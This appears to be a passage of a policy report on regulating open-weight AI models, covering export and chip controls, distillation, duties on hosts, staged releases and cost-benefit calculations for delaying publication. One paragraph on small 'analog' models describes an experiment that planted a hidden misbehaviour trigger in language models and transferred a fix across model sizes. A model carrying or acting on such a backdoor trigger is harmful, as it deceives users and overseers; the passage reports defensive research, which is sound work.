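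Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The weights file itself is a poor chokepoint. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the export of some advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open development outside the system. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

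Extending such a rule to open models would require developers to check who downloads them. Another Just Security article, on software export bans, argues that this would destroy open access and hurt American developers while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Courts might also object on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. Meyers, Sharma and Tridgell (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all.

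### Chips and chipmaking equipment

Governments can restrict chips more effectively than model files. Amodei argues that China cannot make enough advanced chips on its own to build more powerful models than the US. He wants to restrict chips mainly to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority. As a secondary benefit, Chinese companies with fewer chips would have weaker models to publish, which could reduce the risk from open models.

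Chinese companies could get around earlier controls by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, tries to prevent this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

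The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies with US headquarters, subject to reporting. Data centres and exporters must find out who ultimately owns their customers, which will be difficult if a Chinese company rents through several intermediaries.

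The evidence on whether chip controls work is mixed. Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that an American official accused Moonshot of training the model on restricted chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Better enforcement might have slowed Moonshot if the official was right. If Nvidia's chief executive was right, Moonshot came close to the frontier despite the controls, which makes them look less useful. A Lawfare essay calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. That seems too strong, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. But the controls have not created a lead long enough for American officials to ignore foreign models.

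### Distillation

Distillation saves computing, so a company can use it to make up for a shortage of chips. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, but not let them catch up or pull ahead. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it.

Commentators disagree about how important distillation is. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, didn't think it could explain Kimi K3's performance, and that the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks it is becoming less important. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts that Moonshot copied Claude Fable 5, because the model had been available so briefly. Fable had been online for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, but Moonshot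 could have collected answers from older models for much longer.

Masnick also objects to calling distillation theft. He compares it to learning from other people's work, which is how American companies trained their own models, and notes that Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books. In its letter, Nvidia defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying from closed models.

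A sensible policy would punish conduct such as using thousands of false accounts to collect answers in bulk, and leave ordinary distillation legal. Companies can limit suspicious accounts and share warnings. These steps would probably lengthen the American lead by less than supporters hope, because customers can pass answers on and a model has to answer questions to be useful. But they would place little burden on honest users, unless companies started to demand identity documents from everyone.

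### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

Since few people own the hardware for the largest models, governments can also regulate the companies that rent it out or host the models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for dropping export controls that don't work, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. A host can notice a customer attacking hundreds of networks and close the account. It can also run filters that the developer left out.

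Sharma reported in September that the administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If a host had to pay for all the harm a model caused, it would probably stop offering the model, so liability would have much the same effect as a ban. A duty to check high-volume customers, watch for attacks and respond to reports would cost hosts less. That duty should depend on what a model can do, not on where it was made, since a criminal can misuse an American open model just as well as a Chinese one.

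Duties on hosting providers would not apply to a group that owned its machines or rented servers in a country without similar rules. They would also reduce the privacy that draws people to open models, except for users who ran a model at home or in their own offices.

### Whether these measures would amount to a ban

Masnick argues that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models but wants to ban everything that makes them good. Chinese developers need chips and may use distillation, and a compulsory test could stop them from publishing their models. He expects open models to become shared infrastructure, as Linux did, and thinks that if America restricts them, developers will build the next generation of software on foreign ones.

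Amodei's proposals would address part of this. He would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Like MacCarthy, he would apply the same duties to open and closed models. If the threshold for these duties were high, most of the open models that businesses use today could remain available.

But Masnick has a point about the most capable models. A hosted model with dangerous skills might pass the test because of its filters, while the same model would fail if offered for download. A fair test could therefore in effect ban the publication of such models. Treating hosted and downloadable models differently would be justified if the danger were real, but it would also benefit closed developers. The test would be more trustworthy if independent officials set the threshold and published as much of their reasoning as was safe. Amodei also mentions research by AE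 Studio and Anthropic on training models in separate modules, which may allow safer open releases.

### Countries that depend on other people's models

Most countries can't afford to train frontier models, so decisions in Washington and Beijing largely determine what they can use. Several have built national models on foreign open weights. Consensus Drift counts six such projects based wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

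Countries that rely on models published abroad can keep the copies they have, but they depend on foreign developers for the next version. Sharma compares them to the customers of Huawei, the Chinese company that used cheap state loans to supply much of the developing world's telephone equipment. Those customers found it hard to switch once their networks and engineers relied on one supplier. Chinese AI companies similarly offer cloud services, chips and training along with their free models. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

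The comparison is imperfect because replacing a model is much easier than replacing a telephone network. Southeast Asia's main regional models already combine American and Chinese base models so that they don't rely on one country. Sharma accepts that dependence on Chinese models is still shallow but expects it to grow as engineers build more tools around them.

CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would only replace one European dependence with another. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, connects China's draft export controls to this search for national control over AI. CNAS thinks the draft could mark a shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. Countries that built on these models expecting regular free releases could be left with old versions.

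Sharma proposes that the US offer good open models with affordable computing and finance. The US could do this and still require licences for the most dangerous models, since a ministry that wants to translate forms or answer tax questions doesn't need a model with the strongest hacking abilities. The proposal is harder to reconcile with the November chip rule, which requires new licences for several of the countries the US hopes to win over.

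### Agreement between states

A shared rule would answer the displacement objection most directly, because no developer could gain by publishing a dangerous model from another country. Amodei concedes that mandatory testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China has as much reason as anyone to fear a pandemic.

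China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to start discussions on AI after Xi visited the United States. This is still far from a common safety test, and the report describes the wider trade truce between the two countries as fragile.

The easiest agreement to check might be a promise not to publish weights that fail an agreed test for pandemic risk. Publication is visible to everyone, unlike secret training, and each government could test the other's released models itself. But a release that broke the promise could not be undone, so both governments would have to see the test results beforehand, without revealing secrets about their strongest models or teaching each other how to make a weapon. The promise would also leave each side free to build such models in private, which is the danger that worries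 Amodei most.

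## Weighing access against risk

Even if governments agreed on a test for pandemic risk, they would have to decide how bad a result must be to justify keeping a model's weights private. Developers face the same decision with every strong model. The decision is often whether to publish now or wait, and a simple calculation can show what it depends on.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a developer already offers a model on its servers and is thinking of publishing the weights. Four quantities matter:

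- *b* is the monthly benefit of open access over hosted access.
- *m* is the number of months of delay.
- *p* is the probability of catastrophe that the delay removes.
- *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

Delay pays when:

p × L > b × m

Take some invented figures. If open access is worth an extra $2 billion a month, a six-month delay costs $12 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability is:

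$12 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1.2%

The developer should wait if doing so cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.2 percentage points, and publish otherwise.

*p* is the amount by which waiting reduces the risk, which is easy to confuse with the total risk of publishing. If publishing today carries a 5% risk and publishing in six months carries a 4% risk, *p* is 1 percentage point, so this delay isn't worth its cost. However, the rule only compares two publication dates, so the developer must also ask whether publishing is worthwhile at all. If the model will be out of date in 24 months, publishing now brings $48 billion of benefits and $50 billion of expected losses, while waiting six months brings $36 billion of benefits and $40 billion of expected losses. Both options are worse than keeping the model hosted permanently.

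The answer can change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Case | Benefit lost | Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $12 billion | $1 trillion | 1.2% |
| Loss ten times larger | $12 billion | $10 trillion | 0.12% |
| Rival publishes an equal model after two months | $4 billion | $1 trillion | 0.4% |
| Human extinction, at $10 million a life | $12 billion | $80,000 trillion | 0.000015% |

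Because of the rival's release, waiting deprives users of only two months of open access. But the delay also removes less risk, since criminals can use the rival's model from the third month. If defenders fix most of the important flaws in the first few weeks, a two-month delay still removes most of the risk and is well worth the lost access. If they need four months to prepare, it may remove hardly any.

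The extinction figure comes from multiplying eight billion people by a value per life close to those US agencies use. It gives a break-even probability of about one in seven million, but nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model that precisely. The figure also leaves out future generations. Treating the loss as infinite is worse, because it would justify any delay that reduced the risk even slightly and rule out any delay that slightly raised it.

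Economists who study this trade-off reach very different answers depending on what they assume people value. In a 2023 model by Charles Jones, AI speeds up growth but may cause extinction. Whether society should use it depends largely on how risk-averse people are and whether there is a limit to how much better off extra consumption can make them. If there is a limit, even enormous growth can't make up for a sizeable chance of extinction.

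For extinction, it is more useful to compare probabilities with each other than with sums of money. Officials could set a maximum acceptable risk, ask whether a delay raises or lowers the total risk of extinction from all causes, and compare monetary costs and benefits only among options below the maximum. The maximum would be a political judgment, but voters could at least see and debate it.

### What waiting can teach

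Publishing weights is irreversible, and economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs often justifies some restriction on the activity that causes them. Their work helped establish the idea of quasi-option value, the value of what a decision-maker learns by delaying an irreversible step.

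The usual example is a forest that somebody wants to turn into farmland. A forest left standing this year can still be cleared next year, but a cleared forest can't be restored to what it was. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that the ordinary method compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for ever, and leaves out the option of waiting to see how valuable the forest is.

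The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has an undiscovered dangerous ability. If it does, publishing the weights would create a 30% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $300 billion. If it doesn't, publishing them is harmless. Open access is again worth $2 billion a month until the model goes out of date in 24 months.

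| Decision | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 48 − 0.1 × 300 | $18 billion |
| Never publish | | $0 |
| Wait six months, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0.9 × 36 | $32.4 billion |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, publish anyway | 36 − 0.1 × 300 | $6 billion |
| Wait six months for a test that catches half of dangerous models | 0.95 × 36 − 0.05 × 300 | $19.2 billion |

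An official who considered only the first two options would publish now. Waiting for a perfect test is worth $14.4 billion more than publishing now, and this difference is the quasi-option value. With a test that catches only half of dangerous models, waiting is barely better than publishing now. If the test also rejected 5% of safe models, waiting would be slightly worse.

Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only if someone will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. Nobody learns anything if the weights just sit on a locked server for six months. Waiting is also less valuable if a rival is about to publish an equal model, because good information may arrive too late to matter. Today's tests are better at finding danger than at proving safety, so a clean result after six months should reassure people less than a bad result should alarm them.

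Focusing on the value of waiting can also distract from larger uncertainties. The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest. But this mattered much less than how the forests were valued, including what they were worth to the rest of the world. The same may be true of AI, where experts' estimates of the risk can differ by a factor of ten or more.

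### A model of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, every industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become.

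Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If the initial probability is μ, and a disaster that is coming arrives at an average rate of λ a year, the probability after *t* quiet years is:

μe^(−λt) ÷ (1 − μ + μe^(−λt))

In the example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The best policy is to introduce the new technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least harm, then add others slowly, reaching all of them after about 40 years.

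If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a delay of a few years loses little of it. This result holds only when a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. If the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption, though gradual adoption is still best.

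The 40-year figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% figure by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. They assumed that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology, and they said that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

The formula also shows that a developer learns little from a short, passive delay. Six months without a disaster lowers the 20% probability only to 19.6%, and 20 years without one lowers it to 8.4%. To learn something useful in six months, a developer has to look for problems actively.

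In the model, the higher the chance of getting stuck with a technology, the later society should adopt it. The model is about using AI, not publishing weights, but the same reasoning supports wide hosted use first and publication later. Published weights are permanent, while a hosted AI model can be switched off, although that may be hard for schools or companies that have come to rely on it.

Gans (2025) argued in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, slow adoption means slow learning, and faster adoption is generally better. His argument is stronger when adoption can be reversed, so it supports releasing hosted models quickly more than it supports publishing weights. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) proposed that a regulator first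 decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would approve the system or withdraw it. An open-weight model would have to stay on a server during the trial, because the regulator could not withdraw the weights once they were published.

### People who cannot wait

Opponents of delay can reply that delay is also irreversible. Publishing a model's weights in September does not help a patient whose illness it would have caught in March while running in a clinic without internet access. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that a delay usually reduces the total benefit and can miss the period when acting would have done the most good. Similarly, in climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if warming proves mild, but the warming that happens during a delay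 may also be permanent.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats waiting as free. The rule can take account of it by counting lives on both sides. Suppose open access would save 500 more lives a month than hosted access, and the catastrophe would kill a million people. A six-month delay costs 3,000 lives, so it is justified only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than:

3,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.3%

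The 500 should include only people whom a hosted model could not have helped. Most patients whose doctors use AI have an internet connection, so probably far fewer lives depend on open weights than on AI in general.

An unnecessary delay causes deaths that can't be undone, but officials can quickly end it and prevent further deaths, whereas nobody can reverse an unwise publication. This justifies some extra caution about publishing, though not unlimited caution, and it means little to the family of the patient in the clinic. The people harmed by a delay may also be different from those it protects, and adding up totals hides this.

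### Options between open and closed

A developer can often keep much of the benefit of openness without publishing the weights at once. The main proposals preserve different benefits and need different evidence before access widens:

| Option | Benefits it keeps | Risk it removes | What would justify wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Hosted use early, customisation later, downloads last | Misuse before defenders have prepared | Fixed flaws, records of misuse, tests of the retrained model |
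| Downloads for verified researchers | Research that needs the full weights | Easy access for criminals, unless a copy leaks | Passing agreed safety thresholds, with no leaks |
| Release by risk zone | Full openness for low-risk models | Publication of the most dangerous models | New tests that put the altered model in a lower zone |
| Small analogue | Some safety research and teaching | Public access to most of the large model's abilities | Proof that findings about the small model hold for the large one |
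| Fixed lag | Everything, but late | Misuse during the first months | Only the passage of time, unless officials can object |

Thinking Machines, the American AI company led by Mira Murati, published an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company would release more dangerous models. Trusted defenders would get hosted access first so that they could find and fix flaws. Some could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build tools that detect attacks. Vetted safety researchers would get access to the model's internal workings, and the public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. At each step the company would choose the most open option the evidence supported, so it might never publish the weights.

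Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful addition to the usual sequence. It is riskier than ordinary hosted access because retraining can bring out dangerous abilities, but the company hosting the model can still watch for misuse and cut customers off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend hosted fine-tuning.

Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested the model itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the model to comply with harmful requests. The retrained version was no more dangerous than open models people could already download. The company held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

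Neither version was at the frontier, so these releases did not test the hardest part of the plan. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't decided what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage or stopping it. Without criteria, a company under commercial pressure can declare any result good enough. It would be better to set them before the first stage, for example by requiring that owners of the most important software have fixed 90% of the serious flaws the model found.

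### Tiers and risk zones

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled system that doesn't give them the weights. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds.

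Verified downloads keep more of the research benefit than any hosted service, but every copy is another chance for a leak. If 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With ten laboratories, it is just under 10%. Verified downloads therefore suit models whose publication would be regrettable but tolerable. A sandbox is safer for models whose publication would be worse than that. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough for any open tier, so most of the world would not have access to them.

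The framework that the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to write sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model, must add protections to a yellow one and limit or stage its release, and must hold back a red one. Tse and colleagues base the decision on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once someone has altered it, and how well society could withstand the harm. They want the closest scrutiny for open models that are stronger than the best closed ones, and light checks for models well behind them. A developer should also repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use.

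Including society's defences makes sense, because the same hacking ability is less dangerous once people have repaired their software. A model could therefore move from yellow to green without changing. But published weights reach every country at once, and a developer that judges the risk by well-defended banks in Shanghai or New York may overlook hospitals elsewhere that still run old software. The framework also relies on an overall judgment, with no formula for combining the four factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

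### Small analogues and fixed delays

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that companies keep their frontier models closed but be required to publish a small "analog" of each one they release. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and be trained on the same data and on the large model's outputs. For a model the size of Kimi K3, it would have 14 billion to 140 billion parameters. The researchers estimated that making and hosting an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759. Even 20 times that would be a small expense for a frontier developer.

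The proposal depends on whether safety findings from the small model apply to the large one. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger in several models that made them misbehave. They found an adjustment that stopped the misbehavior in a model with half a billion parameters and transferred it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. The trigger had worked nearly every time in the larger models, but it worked less than 5% of the time after the adjustment. In another experiment, adjustments found in models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion.

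These results are encouraging, but the larger models were only about three to eight times the size of the small ones. Under the proposal, a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analogue. Researchers also can't use an analogue to study a dangerous ability that appears only in the large model. If an analogue inherited a dangerous ability, publishing it would be risky, so Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check first. Analogues are a cheap way to help researchers, but they would do little for a company that wants its own copy of the best model.

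The proposal would also require companies to publish each analogue within one to three months of releasing the large model. A government could apply the same kind of fixed lag to full models by requiring developers to publish their weights, for example, a year after the hosted launch. Businesses and researchers could plan around the date, and developers would have a year to earn back their costs.

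A one-year lag before a model is published protects better against hacking than against biological threats. Defenders can spend the year using the model to find and repair flaws, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit once it is published. But a model that can help someone make a pandemic virus in 2026 will still be able to in 2027, and vaccines and better disease monitoring may take much longer than a year. A fixed lag therefore needs an exception that lets officials stop a release, which raises the same question about the burden of proof as a licence does.

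### One model, stage by stage

A hypothetical frontier model is very good at hacking. Its developer removed dangerous biology from the training data. The model will be out of date 19 months after completion. Open access is worth $8 billion a month to the public and hosted access $6 billion. The developer estimates that publishing the weights immediately would create a 4% chance of a cyberattack that does $1 trillion in damage.

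In the first month, only 200 vetted defenders can use the model. Because the public has no access, the month costs the full $8 billion. The defenders find thousands of flaws, and software companies fix the worst of them. The estimated risk of publishing falls from 4% to 2.5%, which reduces expected losses by $15 billion, so the month of restricted access is worthwhile.

For the next three months anyone can use the hosted version, so the public loses only the $2 billion a month that open access would add, or $6 billion in total. The developer sees from its records that criminals are trying the model mainly on old office equipment, and manufacturers rush out fixes. The estimated risk falls to 1.5%, saving another $10 billion.

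The developer could publish at this point, with 15 months of benefits left, or add a three-month third stage in which approved researchers study the model in a sandbox and retrain it to be as dangerous as possible. Further repairs during this stage should reduce the risk of a cyberattack by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $3 billion, less than the stage's $6 billion cost. But there is a 10% chance that retraining restores the model's missing biology knowledge. In that case, publishing would create a 0.5% chance of a pandemic costing $20 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion.

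publish now: $30 billion − $15 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion = $5 billion

run the third stage: 0.9 × ($24 billion − $12 billion) = $10.8 billion

The third stage is worth running because the researchers might find that they can restore the model's dangerous biology capabilities. If they do, the developer keeps the model hosted and could publish a small analogue after checking that it doesn't have the same problem. The developer should reconsider only if defences against pandemics improve a great deal or new tests overturn the finding.

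If the researchers find nothing, the remaining benefit of publishing is $24 billion and the expected loss is $12 billion. Waiting three more months would cost $6 billion and, if it lowered the risk only from 1.2% to 1%, would reduce the expected loss by only $2 billion, so the developer should publish.

That last decision is sensitive to small errors in the risk estimate. If the true risk were 2.4% instead of 1.2%, a difference too small for existing tests to detect, publishing would bring no net benefit. A regulator could allow for error by requiring the benefits of publication to be at least three times the expected loss. Under that rule, this model would stay hosted because its ratio is only two to one, while a translation model with almost no dangerous abilities would pass easily.
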